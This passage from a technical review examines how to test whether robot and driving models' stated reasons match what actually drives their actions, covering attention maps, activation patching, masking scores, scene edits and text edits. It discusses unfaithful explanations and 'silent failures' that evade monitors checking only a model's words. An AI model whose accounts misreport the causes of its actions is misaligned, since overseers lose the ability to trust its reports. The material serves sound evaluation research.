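| π0.5, image blocked during generation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, text blocked during generation | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| OpenVLA, unaltered | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, image blocked during generation | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA, text blocked during generation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

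The knockout alone does little harm to the models' performance. Blocking only the instruction's words lowered π0.5's score by an average of 1.3 points, and blocking a line-break token lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4.

OpenVLA's peak attention fell on the robot or an object much more often than π0.5's did, but π0.5 depended more on access to the image during generation. A tester who used the location of peak attention to judge which model depended more on the image at that stage would therefore choose the wrong one.

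OpenVLA still needs the image. When Shi and colleagues removed the image during prefill, the model's success fell to zero on all four suites. In OpenVLA the prompt comes after the image patches, so the prompt's tokens can take in information about the image during prefill and pass it to the action tokens later. Blocking "text" during generation may therefore also block information from the image.

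π0.5 shows signs of the same thing. On LIBERO-10, blocking the token that opens the sequence and the line break after the instruction cost it 36 points, while blocking the instruction's words cost 7.5. Those two tokens have no content of their own, so they probably hold information gathered from elsewhere.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) provides more direct evidence using *activation patching*, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. For instance, the state might be copied from a run with the instruction to pick up the banana into a run with the instruction to pick up the apple, with the two fruits' positions swapped between runs. If copying the state at one token redirects the arm, that token held information the model used to control the arm. In π0.5 and two other models, the token for the object's name determined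 which object the arm went for, and later text tokens carried information about that object's location. In π0.5, image tokens also carried some of the location information.

A patch's token may also contain information from outside the patch. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) infers from π0.5's attention that the image tokens already contain most of the instruction's meaning when the model generates a movement. A heatmap from a deep layer therefore shows which tokens the action drew on, which is not quite the same as showing which pixels it drew on.

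The patching study also casts doubt on averaging a map over all layers. In each model, most of the influence on the movement passed through one to three adjacent layers, so the average would consist mostly of weights that hardly affect the movement. When one model, MolmoBot, kept only three of its 36 connections between the backbone and the action decoder, it succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the full model.

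### Painting over objects and changing the instruction

Editing the input avoids the problem of information moving between tokens, because the removed content never enters the network. Shi and colleagues painted over parts of the camera image in a color that matched the background or in black. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell, averaged over the four suites.

| What they painted over | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
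|---|---|---|
| Target object, in background color | 76 | 48 |
| Target object, in black | 46 | 16 |
| Gripper, in background color | 53 | 52 |
| Gripper, in black | 7 | 9 |
| Whole robot, in background color | 56 | 69 |
| Everything except robot and objects, in black | 25 | 30 |

OpenVLA started from an average of only 69.5%, so hiding the robot reduced it to almost nothing. Both models depended on the gripper's location but hardly on its appearance. Painting the gripper black leaves a silhouette that shows where it is, whereas painting it the background color removes the silhouette too. A tester who used only black would have concluded that the gripper hardly mattered.

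Another model, X-VLA, succeeded in 94.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes with the target object painted out in the background color, compared with 98.6% normally. It may have learned where the objects usually are, or the paint may have left a visible trace. If it had learned the locations, an account such as "Reaching for the soup because I see it there" would be plausible but unfaithful.

Shi and colleagues also changed the objects named in the instruction. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" lowered π0.5's success rate from 75% to 30%, but replacing a white mug with a red one raised it from 75% to 100%. They conclude that the words have limited influence and the policy often stays with the original task. The rates move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 trials each, so small differences are weak evidence. A success rate also doesn't show which object the arm reached for. If the simulator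 kept checking the original goal, a high score after the edit would mean that the robot had ignored the new word.

### Whether attention is evidence of cause

Robotics papers often present attention maps as if they showed what caused a movement. *WorldGuide* (2026), for example, shows maps that peak where a gripper touches a tool. It concludes from the low attention weights on wall tiles and countertops that the model has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise", which it could have tested by changing the tiles and checking whether the model's actions changed.

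The dispute over such inferences began with networks that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction. They found that neither was reliably true. For example, one network gave a high weight to the word "waste" when it classified a movie review as negative, but very different weights, with the emphasis on "was", produced the same prediction.

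They also compared attention with a gradient measure, which estimates how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. For one set of movie reviews, the rank correlation averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that did not mix information between words before applying attention. This matters for robots because VLAs mix information between tokens in every layer.

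Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the two researchers tried to train networks to use very different attention weights and found this difficult, with results that depended on the task. A simpler network also did significantly better when given the learned weights, so the weights had captured something real about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could not have been essential there.

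Both sides have support from robotics. *DTP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention three VLAs gave to image regions irrelevant to the task. All three gave these regions more attention in failed episodes than in successful ones (p < 0.001), especially while the robot was grasping or moving the object. Stray attention is therefore a useful warning sign, but this result doesn't show that it caused the failures, since a cluttered scene could produce both.

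Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, edited the values that π0.5's tokens supply and left the attention weights unchanged. The first and last of its 50 action tokens receive disproportionate attention. Replacing their values with those from a different scene lowered success by 3 to 7 points, while replacing the values of two ordinary action tokens lowered it by 25 to 28. The comparison is a little uneven because the robot carried out only the first five actions of each plan, so the last token's action never ran. The token that opens the sequence also receives a lot of attention, and setting its value to zero raised success in both runs, by 13.2 and 6.0 points.

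This can happen because a token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value, and a heatmap shows only the weight. Even the product doesn't show what later layers do with the contribution. A high weight is a good reason to test a region, but it is weak evidence that the region caused the movement.

### Hiding regions and measuring the change in the action

An *attribution* is an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Interventional methods produce one by changing the input. In an early version for driving, *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) divided the attention map into blobs, set the weights in each blob to zero and kept only the blobs that changed the steering. Kim and colleagues later reported that this removed about 60% of the high-attention pixels.

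Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, drop attention altogether and work from the image. Their *Interventional Significance Score* (ISS) takes four steps.

1. Run the policy on the original image and record the action *a**.
2. Divide the image into a 7-by-7 grid, keep each cell with probability *p* and blur the rest.
3. Run the policy on the blurred image and record the squared difference between the new action and *a**.
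4. Repeat with *N* random masks, then average the differences for each location over the masks that hid it.

In symbols, the score of location *i* is

Sᵢ = (1 / N(1 − p)) Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) ‖aₖ − a*‖²

Here mᵢₖ is 1 if mask *k* kept the location and 0 if the mask hid it, and aₖ is the action under that mask. Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks with *p* = 0.3, so each mask blurs about 70% of the image.

The score is good for ranking locations but not for measuring their effect. If hiding the mug always changes the action by 1 and hiding the wall never changes it, the mug scores 1, but the wall scores 0.7 because 70% of the masks that hide the wall also hide the mug. The wall therefore gets 41% (0.7/1.7) of the two locations' total score despite having no effect. Subtracting the average change over all masks, 0.7, leaves the mug with 0.3 and the wall with 0. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't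 change the ranking.

The paper's second measure, the *Nuisance Mass Ratio* (NMR), measures how much of the attribution falls on things that should not matter, such as wall colors, reflections and objects unrelated to the task. The main text defines it as the share of the most important locations that lie on irrelevant things, while an appendix defines it as the irrelevant things' share of the total score. The first definition is safer, as the wall example shows, because it depends only on how the locations are ranked.

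Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, running 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of trials on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones. Success rates tended to be lower when a larger share of the most important 10% of locations was irrelevant, with a correlation of −0.77.

The correlation is impressive, but it probably overstates how well the measure works. Zhang and colleagues tried five cutoffs and highlighted the one with the strongest result. The 205 data points come from only 41 tasks, and success on many of the familiar tasks barely varied between seeds. Tasks also differ in ways that could affect both the measure and the success rate. For example, a task with small objects leaves more background in the image and is harder to do.

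To test whether ISS tracks the policy's behavior, the paper altered the irrelevant regions in three ways and checked whether the attribution map changed more when the action changed more.

| Method | Correlation between change in map and change in action |
|---|---|
| ISS | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Size of each patch's internal signal | 0.33 to 0.47 |

ISS has an advantage in this test because it is itself calculated from changes in the action. Also, the attention in the table comes from the vision encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction or any action token. The comparison therefore does not show whether ISS does better than the action-to-image maps that Shi and colleagues used.

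ISS is also slow, taking 5.18 seconds per step compared with 0.079 seconds for one run of the policy, so it can be used on recorded runs but not while a robot is moving. More fundamentally, it assumes the policy has one main course of action. A robot that could go around an obstacle on either side might switch sides for reasons unrelated to the mask, and ISS would measure the switch as a large effect of the hidden region. Testers should therefore start each pair of runs from the same random numbers and measure the *noise floor*, the variation between repeated runs when nothing has been edited. Zheng and colleagues found that in 7% to 11% of episodes, one of two executions of the same policy succeeded and the other failed, because of small differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

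### Joining the measures to an account

Shi et al. and Zhang et al. worked with policies that output movements but no account of them. To check a statement like "Reaching left because the mug is there", a tester also needs to measure what the words depended on.

Random masks can show which parts of the image the action depended on and which parts the word "mug" depended on. For each mask, the tester records how much the action changes and how far the probability of "mug" falls, with the earlier words of the account held fixed. Averaging these changes as in ISS, then subtracting the overall average, gives one map for the action and one for the word. If the word depends on the mug's pixels but the action depends on a bowl beside it, the account is probably unfaithful. If the account is faithful, the mug should also score clearly higher on the action map than objects of similar size that the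 account doesn't mention. A 7-by-7 grid may be too coarse for this, because the mug and the bowl could share a cell.

Testing a model that writes before it acts takes an extra step, because hiding the mug can change the text, which can change the movement. With the mug hidden, the tester should measure the action once with the original text held fixed and once with newly generated text. If hiding the mug changes the movement only when the model generates new text, the information about the mug reached the movement through the text. Under the mediator definition, that supports the account. A tester who ran only the fixed-text version would find that the movement didn't depend on the mug's pixels and might wrongly reject the account.

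To compare two maps, Kim and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the maps are identical and grows as they differ:

D = Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the action map's share on region *i* and βᵢ is the word map's. In the ten-patch example, the action map put 0.40 on the mug, 0.35 on the hand and 0.25 elsewhere. Suppose the map for "mug" puts 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 on the same regions. The divergence is 0.53, mostly because the action map puts much more weight on the hand. An arm has to locate its own hand to reach anything, and the account is not wrong for leaving that out. If the tester removes the hand from both maps and rescales them, the divergence falls to 0.15.

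A model can be asked to mark the region of the image it used, but that mark is one more account and needs the same checks. Models that answer questions about images already do something similar when they crop the image to gather evidence. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that even when such a model answered correctly, it had cropped the relevant region only about half the time.

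Some accounts cite the absence of something, so there is no region of the image to check. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a car drives forward "because there are no other cars in its lane". In other cases, one region contains several possible causes. Chen and colleagues describe a car whose attention map highlights the left side of the road when it cannot turn left. That side has both vehicles and a solid double line, so the map would fit an account that named either one. To tell which one mattered, a tester would have to remove the vehicles from the image and leave the line.

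## Changing the scene and watching both the words and the action

Suppose a car's account reads "Slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". If the pedestrian is why the car slows, the car should keep its speed when only the pedestrian is removed from the scene, and its account should no longer mention one. A *scene edit*, a controlled change to what the robot sees, tests this in five steps.

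1. Run the model on the original scene and record its words and its planned path.
2. Find the cause that the words name.
3. Remove or alter that cause in every image the model receives.
4. Run the model again with all other inputs and the random seed unchanged, and let it write a new account.
5. Check whether the words changed and whether the path changed.

A scene edit changes something mentioned in the account, whereas the random masks used to produce an attribution map hide parts of the image regardless of what the account contains. The edited scene still looks like an ordinary street, and the model can describe it again.

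### Four outcomes

The words and the action can each change or stay the same, and Mayumu and colleagues name the four combinations. The last column shows what each combination suggests if the edit removed the pedestrian mentioned in the account.

| Words | Action | Name | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes | Faithful | The pedestrian probably mattered to both, if the new words fit the new path |
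| Same | Changes | Silent failure | The pedestrian affected the path, but the new account doesn't show it |
| Change | Same | Reason-only shift | The words depended on the pedestrian, but the path may not have |
| Same | Same | Robust | Neither depended on the pedestrian |

The names suit some edits better than others. "Robust" is a good result if the edit added a smudge to the lens. But if the edit removed the pedestrian, "robust" means the car still slows and its explanation still mentions a pedestrian who isn't there.

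Sometimes the action should stay the same when the scene changes. If the traffic light is also red, the car should still stop when the pedestrian is removed, and its new account should cite the light.

Mayumu and colleagues consider silent failures the most dangerous outcome, because a monitor that checks only the words cannot detect them. Suppose dirt on the lens shifts a car's path a meter toward the curb while its text still reads "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear". The operator sees the same sentence, and comparing it with the scene wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the road is clear. A reason-only shift at least gives the operator a new sentence to investigate.

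### Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates the procedure for models that answer questions about images, using a four-stage test called EDCT.

1. The model answers a question about an image, then explains its answer in five or six sentences, using the visual feature that mattered most.
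2. A second language model extracts the visual concepts that the explanation relies on and writes an instruction for changing one of them.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction by *inpainting*, which means repainting part of an image so that it blends in with the rest.
4. The first model answers the same question about the edited image and explains its new answer. A language-model judge then scores both.

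For instance, a model might say that a man is a doctor because he has a stethoscope around his neck. The editor replaces the stethoscope with large red headphones. The judge gives the new answer a 1 if it fits the change and a 0 if not, and scores the new explanation the same way. The product of the two scores is the *consistency score* for that concept, and the explanation's score is the average over its concepts.

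Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 image-question pairs from OK-VQA, a set of questions that require everyday knowledge.

| Model | Answer | Explanation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3 14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

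The scores depend heavily on the language model that extracts the concepts and judges the answers. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B in this role lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop as large as its lead over the next-best model. Changing the image editor made much less difference.

This version required the output to change whenever the editor altered a concept described as decisive in the explanation. That is too strict, because a model that recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield should still call it a car when the headlights are removed. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows the answer to stay the same if the remaining evidence supports it, as long as the explanation stops citing the removed evidence.

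They also added an automatic check on the edits. It outlines the target object and accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. These limits could allow an edit that changed a larger share of the background than of the target, but the check's results matched one human annotator's on 90% of 128 edits and another's on 95%.

The new benchmark has 300 image-question pairs, 80 of them about driving scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash again did best of six models, with a consistency score of 0.60 overall and 0.65 on driving. After a single edit to the image, 71% of its answers fitted the new version, but only 61% of its explanations did. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

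A low score doesn't always mean that the explanations were unfaithful. In one example, the editor replaced a racket's strings with a solid surface, and the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. If the model mistook the new surface for strings and answered because of that, its explanation gave the real cause of its answer but was wrong about the image, as in the example of the car with the imaginary speed bumps. Ding and colleagues accept that the model may have misread the image. They also say that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency.

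### From an answer to a movement

EDCT was built for still images and short answers. A driving model receives several seconds of images from several cameras, so the tester has to remove the object from all of them. The path nearly always shifts a little, so the tester also has to decide how much movement counts as a change, and must check that the new path fits the new words.

Manalu and colleagues come closest to this. They took the object named in each model's reasoning text and outlined it in every relevant frame, using a detector and a video segmentation model. People corrected the outlines, and an image editor removed the object. This gave 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They then ran each model on the original and edited images with the same seeds.

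The new text never treated the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the models' mentions of objects depend on what is in the images. But the paths did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote "Nudge left due to the vehicle entering from the right", but the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such cases but don't count them, so how often they happen is unknown.

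The path may also stay the same because of inputs the tester did not edit. Manalu and colleagues left the car's recorded motion and text inputs unchanged. If the car had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, the motion record still contains the braking after the tester removes the pedestrian, and the model may continue to slow for that reason alone. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing a moment before the car reacts. Text inputs can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) found that text cues changed models' explanations of chest X-rays more than visual cues did.

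Some models hardly use the images. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced a driving agent's camera images with a contradictory scene, and its planning scores barely changed. Editing the scene could reveal little about that agent's accounts. A tester should therefore also blank the cameras to check whether the images affect the path and how far it can move. In Manalu and colleagues' experiments, blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 3.28 meters and AutoVLA's by 2.58 meters.

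### Blurring the camera

Mayumu and colleagues applied their four-way classification to Alpamayo-R1. They blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of each with a rectangle, to imitate bad weather and a damaged sensor. The last column of the table, calculated from their totals, shows how many runs would fall in each row if changes in the words were unrelated to changes in the path.

| Outcome | Runs | Share | Expected if unrelated |
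|---|---|---|---|
| Both changed | 221 | 83.4% | 220.9 |
| Only the path changed | 38 | 14.3% | 38.1 |
| Only the words changed | 5 | 1.9% | 5.1 |
| Neither changed | 1 | 0.4% | 0.9 |

The words changed in 226 of the 265 valid runs and the path in 259. If the two were unrelated, both would change in 226 × 259 / 265 runs, or 220.9, and the actual number was 221. The 83.4% that the paper labels faithful is therefore no evidence that the words and the path responded together. (It is weak evidence against a connection too, because only six paths stayed the same.)

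Much of the change in the text may have been noise. Each clip ran three times without blur, using different random seeds, and in 88 of 100 clips the three texts were not all the same. In those clips, at least two of the three pairs of texts differ, so two unblurred runs of the same clip would differ between 59% and 88% of the time. With blur, the text differed in 85% of runs. Mayumu and colleagues do not say whether the blurred runs reused the original seeds. If they didn't, the seeds alone could explain nearly all the changes. Even with the same seed, a tiny change in the image can lead the model to choose a different word early on, which may change the rest of the sentence.

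The paths were also noisy. Mayumu and colleagues sampled two paths for each blurred input and reported an average spread of 0.978 meters. With two samples, that puts the paths about 1.4 or 2 meters apart, depending on which variance formula they used. Both paths had the same blur, so it cannot explain the difference. The paper gives no threshold for counting a path as changed, so readers cannot tell how many of the 259 changes were larger than the difference between two samples from the same input.

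The classification also doesn't depend on whether the new words fit the new path. If the text changed from "keep lane" to "stop" while the path changed to a faster one, the run would count as faithful.

Finally, blur does not target the causes named in the account. If a car is slowing for the vehicle ahead and blur shifts its path by 20 centimeters, the car should still give the same reason, but the run would count as a silent failure. The 14.3% is therefore as unreliable a measure of unfaithfulness as the 83.4% is of faithfulness.

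### Painting hazards onto the road

Foutter and colleagues added causes to the scene instead of removing them. In 66 driving scenes, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro paint a hazard into the front camera's image, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way. Gemini then judged the driving model's responses using the original and edited images, the model's output for each, plots of the two paths and a table of their differences at each second. It was not told what the hazard was. It scored the words, the path and their consistency with each other from 0 to 2 each, and only a 2 counted as a success.

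This judge addresses the question that Mayumu and colleagues' classification leaves out. The words must identify the hazard and state a sensible reaction, the path must change in a sensible direction, and the words and path must fit together. The paper's percentages correspond to the following numbers of scenes.

| Model | Words | Path | Joint response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the Pinocchio critic | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
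| Trained for path accuracy only | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained with a general language-model judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Foutter and colleagues describe a success rate of 7.6%, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, as a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference is only two scenes, with five successes against three. If the two models were equally good, eight successes would split at least this unevenly almost three times in four, so the result is weak evidence of any improvement.

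The difference in path responses, 21 versus 10, is less likely to be luck, but Alpamayo 1.5 differs from the other model in much more than the critic. The model trained for path accuracy, which responded in 16 scenes, is a fairer comparison because it started from the same checkpoint. Gemini also labeled the critic's training data, which may have given the model trained with the critic an advantage when Gemini was the judge.

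The low scores are more informative. Every model failed to give a joint response in more than 90% of the scenes. Some of these failures may be due to the images, which were AI-generated, since none of the models had seen such images in training. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat the results as a rough signal.

### Designing an edit that can support a conclusion

The edit should target the cause that the account names, which the blur did not do. The tester should also compare its effect with that of a *placebo edit*, a change of similar size that should not matter if the account is faithful. For the car that slows for a pedestrian, the placebo edit could be removing a parked car from the far side of the road.

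*CausalDriveBench*, a set of causal questions about driving scenes by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, offers a way to choose placebos. It sorts visible objects into three kinds:

- An *active* object is one whose absence over the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- A *dormant* object has no such effect now but could within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at the curb.
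- A *distractor* has no plausible way to affect the car.

Distractors make the best placebos, because a cautious car might reasonably drive differently near other things, such as a waiting pedestrian. People need to review these labels. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal graphs they are based on, and annotators had to correct 46% of the 3,189 valid drafts.

Asking the model what it would do without the pedestrian is a poor substitute for removing the pedestrian from the scene. Chembu and colleagues found no correlation across models between accuracy on causal questions and accuracy of the paths planned under a hypothetical change.

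Another useful placebo is to pass the image through the editor without removing anything. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with 500 images and Qwen3.5-9B. When the model answered before explaining, its answer changed for 3.6% of the reprocessed images and 9.4% of those with an object removed. When it reasoned before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%, so reprocessing alone changed more than half as many answers as removing an object did.

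The tester also needs the noise floor, for the words as well as the actions. Suppose that removing the pedestrian moves the path by 1.9 meters on average, removing the parked car moves it by 1.5 meters, and two unedited runs with different seeds are 1.4 meters apart. The effect specific to the pedestrian is

D(pedestrian removed, original) − D(parked car removed, original) = 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 meters

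where D is the average displacement between two paths with the same seed. Most of the 1.9 meters was not due to the pedestrian. The tester should average this difference over many scenes and seeds before drawing a conclusion from it.

A large change must also be in the right direction. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on recognizing emotions in faces, uses two scores to check whether predictions change as they should. *Sensitivity* is the share of tests in which removing a relevant muscle movement shifts the prediction in the right direction. *Invariance* is the share in which removing an irrelevant one leaves the prediction within a set tolerance. For the car, removing the pedestrian should raise the planned speed, and removing the parked car should change it by no more than the noise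 floor. Both scores are necessary because a model that reacts to every edit could do well on sensitivity alone.

Recording how much the output changed is better than recording only whether it changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* first counted a failure only when an answer flipped and the explanation had not mentioned the removed object. Flips were rare, so all eight models scored between 0.86 and 0.96. The paper then correlated mentions of the object with how much the answer probabilities shifted. This showed a clearer difference between explanations written after the answer and reasoning written before it, with average correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 on one dataset.

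Finally, the edited image should look real and contain no trace of the object. A model can still infer that a removed truck is there from its shadow or the glow of its taillights on the road. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three removal tools and chose ObjectClear, which also removes shadows and reflections. It averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The team discarded edits with visible leftovers. Automatic filters may not be enough to catch bad edits. The *Counterfactual Tests* paper's filters rejected about 60% of candidates, but a manual audit of 141 surviving examples still found errors in the edit or its description in 12%.

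### When the edited scene is unlike anything the robot has seen

An edited image may differ from the robot's training data, so a change in behavior may be a reaction to the editing. Placebo edits partly address this. If the editor's artifacts caused the change, removing the parked car with the same editor should have a similar effect. But some artifacts depend on the object removed. To remove a truck that fills half the view, the editor has to invent everything behind it, and removing a small parked car doesn't test the effect of that. The placebo object should therefore match the target in size and position as closely as possible.

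With a simulator, the tester can delete the object and generate the scene again instead of editing the image. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video, has 2,832 such variants. Each one is made by deleting, moving or resizing a single object, or changing its mass, and then simulating the physics again so that later events also change correctly. Changing the mass leaves the first image the same, which would make it a good placebo for a robot arm. The robot's words and movements should not change until the arm touches the object.

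However, a simulated street may be as unfamiliar as an edited one to a model trained on real footage, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. The objection is weaker for a policy trained in the same simulator.

With a robot arm, the tester can take the mug off the table. The camera then records a real scene, but no two physical runs are identical, since the light changes and objects end up a few millimeters from where they were. The tester therefore needs repeated runs with the mug in place to measure how much the results vary when nothing is deliberately changed, and a physical placebo, such as removing a bowl that the arm doesn't need. Cars can be tested similarly on a track with a dummy pedestrian, though only in a limited number of scenes. A practical compromise is to edit images for most tests and physically repeat a random sample of them. If physically removing the pedestrian has a clearly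 different effect from editing the pedestrian out of the image, the tester shouldn't rely on the edited images.

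## Changing the robot's reasoning text and watching the action

Suppose a driving model writes "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear". A tester can replace that sentence with one about stopping for a pedestrian, leave the camera images as they were and let the model plan a path. This is a *text edit*, a change to the reasoning text before the model produces the action, with all other inputs fixed. If the reasoning text controls the action, the car should brake, even though the road is empty. A scene edit, such as removing a pedestrian, changes both the image and whatever the model writes about it, so it cannot easily separate their effects.

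### Making the edit

In the Alpamayo models, the reasoning text sits between two markers. Nguyen and colleagues put new text between them and had the model process it one token at a time, as if the model had just written it. The action decoder then worked from the new text and the original images. ORION describes the scene, lists important objects and gives a driving decision before it plans a path, so they replaced all three answers. They also kept the random numbers the same.

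The editing procedure can itself disturb the model, for example by adding a stray marker. To check for this, the tester runs a *reinsertion control*, taking out the robot's own text and putting it back unaltered. This should not change the action. The two Alpamayo models' planned paths were identical to the originals in all 22 runs. ORION's paths moved by less than 2 millimeters at the three-second mark, probably because of rounding on the graphics processor.

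| Edit | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Keep the plan but drop the list of objects | Whether the action depends on the missing part |
| Replace the text | "Stop" instead of "keep lane" | Whether the action follows the new meaning |
| Swap object names | "Stove" becomes "cream cheese" | Whether the text affects which object the robot goes for |
| Shuffle the words | The same words in random order | Whether the effect survives without the meaning |
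| Repeat one word | The same length with no content | Whether a meaningless text has an effect too |

A paraphrase makes a good placebo edit.

### Cutting the text short

Some robot arms use *embodied chain-of-thought* (ECoT), a fixed series of written steps such as a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the positions of visible objects. Writing this text took one model about 5 seconds per action. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 2.2 seconds by reusing text from the previous moment and generating the steps in parallel. A variant that acts without waiting for the new text took 0.7 seconds. With these shortcuts, an action may use text written for an earlier image, so the researchers wanted to know whether the text still affected the action.

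They defined a measure called *action faithfulness*:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

*A* is the action the model takes after writing all *N* steps, and Aᵢ is the action it takes when the tester forces it to act after only the first *i*. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two actions. Suppose the arm moves 2 centimeters right and 1 centimeter down with the full text, but 2 centimeters right and 3 centimeters down when the model has written only the plan. The distance is 0 + 2 = 2 centimeters. Duan and colleagues take a large distance as a sign that the action depends on the steps still to come.

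On LIBERO, averaged over 1,000 moments, Fast ECoT scored about the same as ordinary ECoT at most cutoffs. It scored slightly lower when the cutoff removed the list of visible objects, which changes often and lags one step behind. The variant that doesn't wait generally scored lower, probably because its text is even older.

The distance was notably small when the model had written no reasoning text. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the model started out as OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. But if the arm moves nearly the same way with no text as with all of it, the text as a whole made little difference. Half-finished text may have led to larger distances only because the model had rarely seen any in training.

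The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change in movement. If the missing text was about reaching for the soup, an arm that ends up closer to the soup without that text can score the same as one that ends up farther away. Action faithfulness can therefore show that the text affects the movement, but not that the movement follows the text's meaning.

### ORION: close agreement, but not because of the meaning

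VLADriveBench tests the same models in two ways, by checking whether their text agrees with their driving and by editing the text. Nguyen and colleagues ran ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator, in scenes that each had one pedestrian, stopped car, traffic light or stop sign. Under their matching rules for speed, ORION's text agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Agreement varied much more for the Alpamayo models.

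| Scene and distance | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, under 10 m | 92% | 40% | 47% |
| Stopped car in the lane, 10 to 20 m | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Green light, under 10 m | 88% | 62% | 50% |
| Stop sign, under 10 m | 76% | 59% | 95% |
| Pedestrian in the lane, under 10 m | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The Alpamayo figures are low partly because these models brake early, so the car is often already moving very slowly while its text still reads "slow down".

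ORION's text described the scene much less accurately than the Alpamayo models' text did. When a pedestrian was in its lane 10 to 20 meters ahead, ORION mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for both Alpamayo models. In the same scenes, 50% to 72% of ORION's texts described something that wasn't there, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. When ORION was close to a red light, only 54% of its texts that mentioned the light got the color right. A manual review found that 14.3% of 126 ORION texts contradicted themselves, while the Alpamayo rate was below 0.2%. Text this unreliable seems an unlikely basis for ORION's driving, even though the two agree closely.

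Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty city street. This shortened the path ORION planned for the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 meters. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 meters. Filling the text with the single word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on this route, shortened it by 0.846 meters.

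They repeated the experiment with nine random seeds on each of two empty roads. The table gives the average change in the distance planned for the next three seconds.

| Text inserted into ORION | City street | Suburban road |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text from a moment of braking | −0.43 m | −0.31 m |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 m | −0.24 m |
| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | −1.14 m |
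| "Depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 m | +0.26 m |
| "Depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | −5.32 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m | +0.09 m |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m | +0.13 m |
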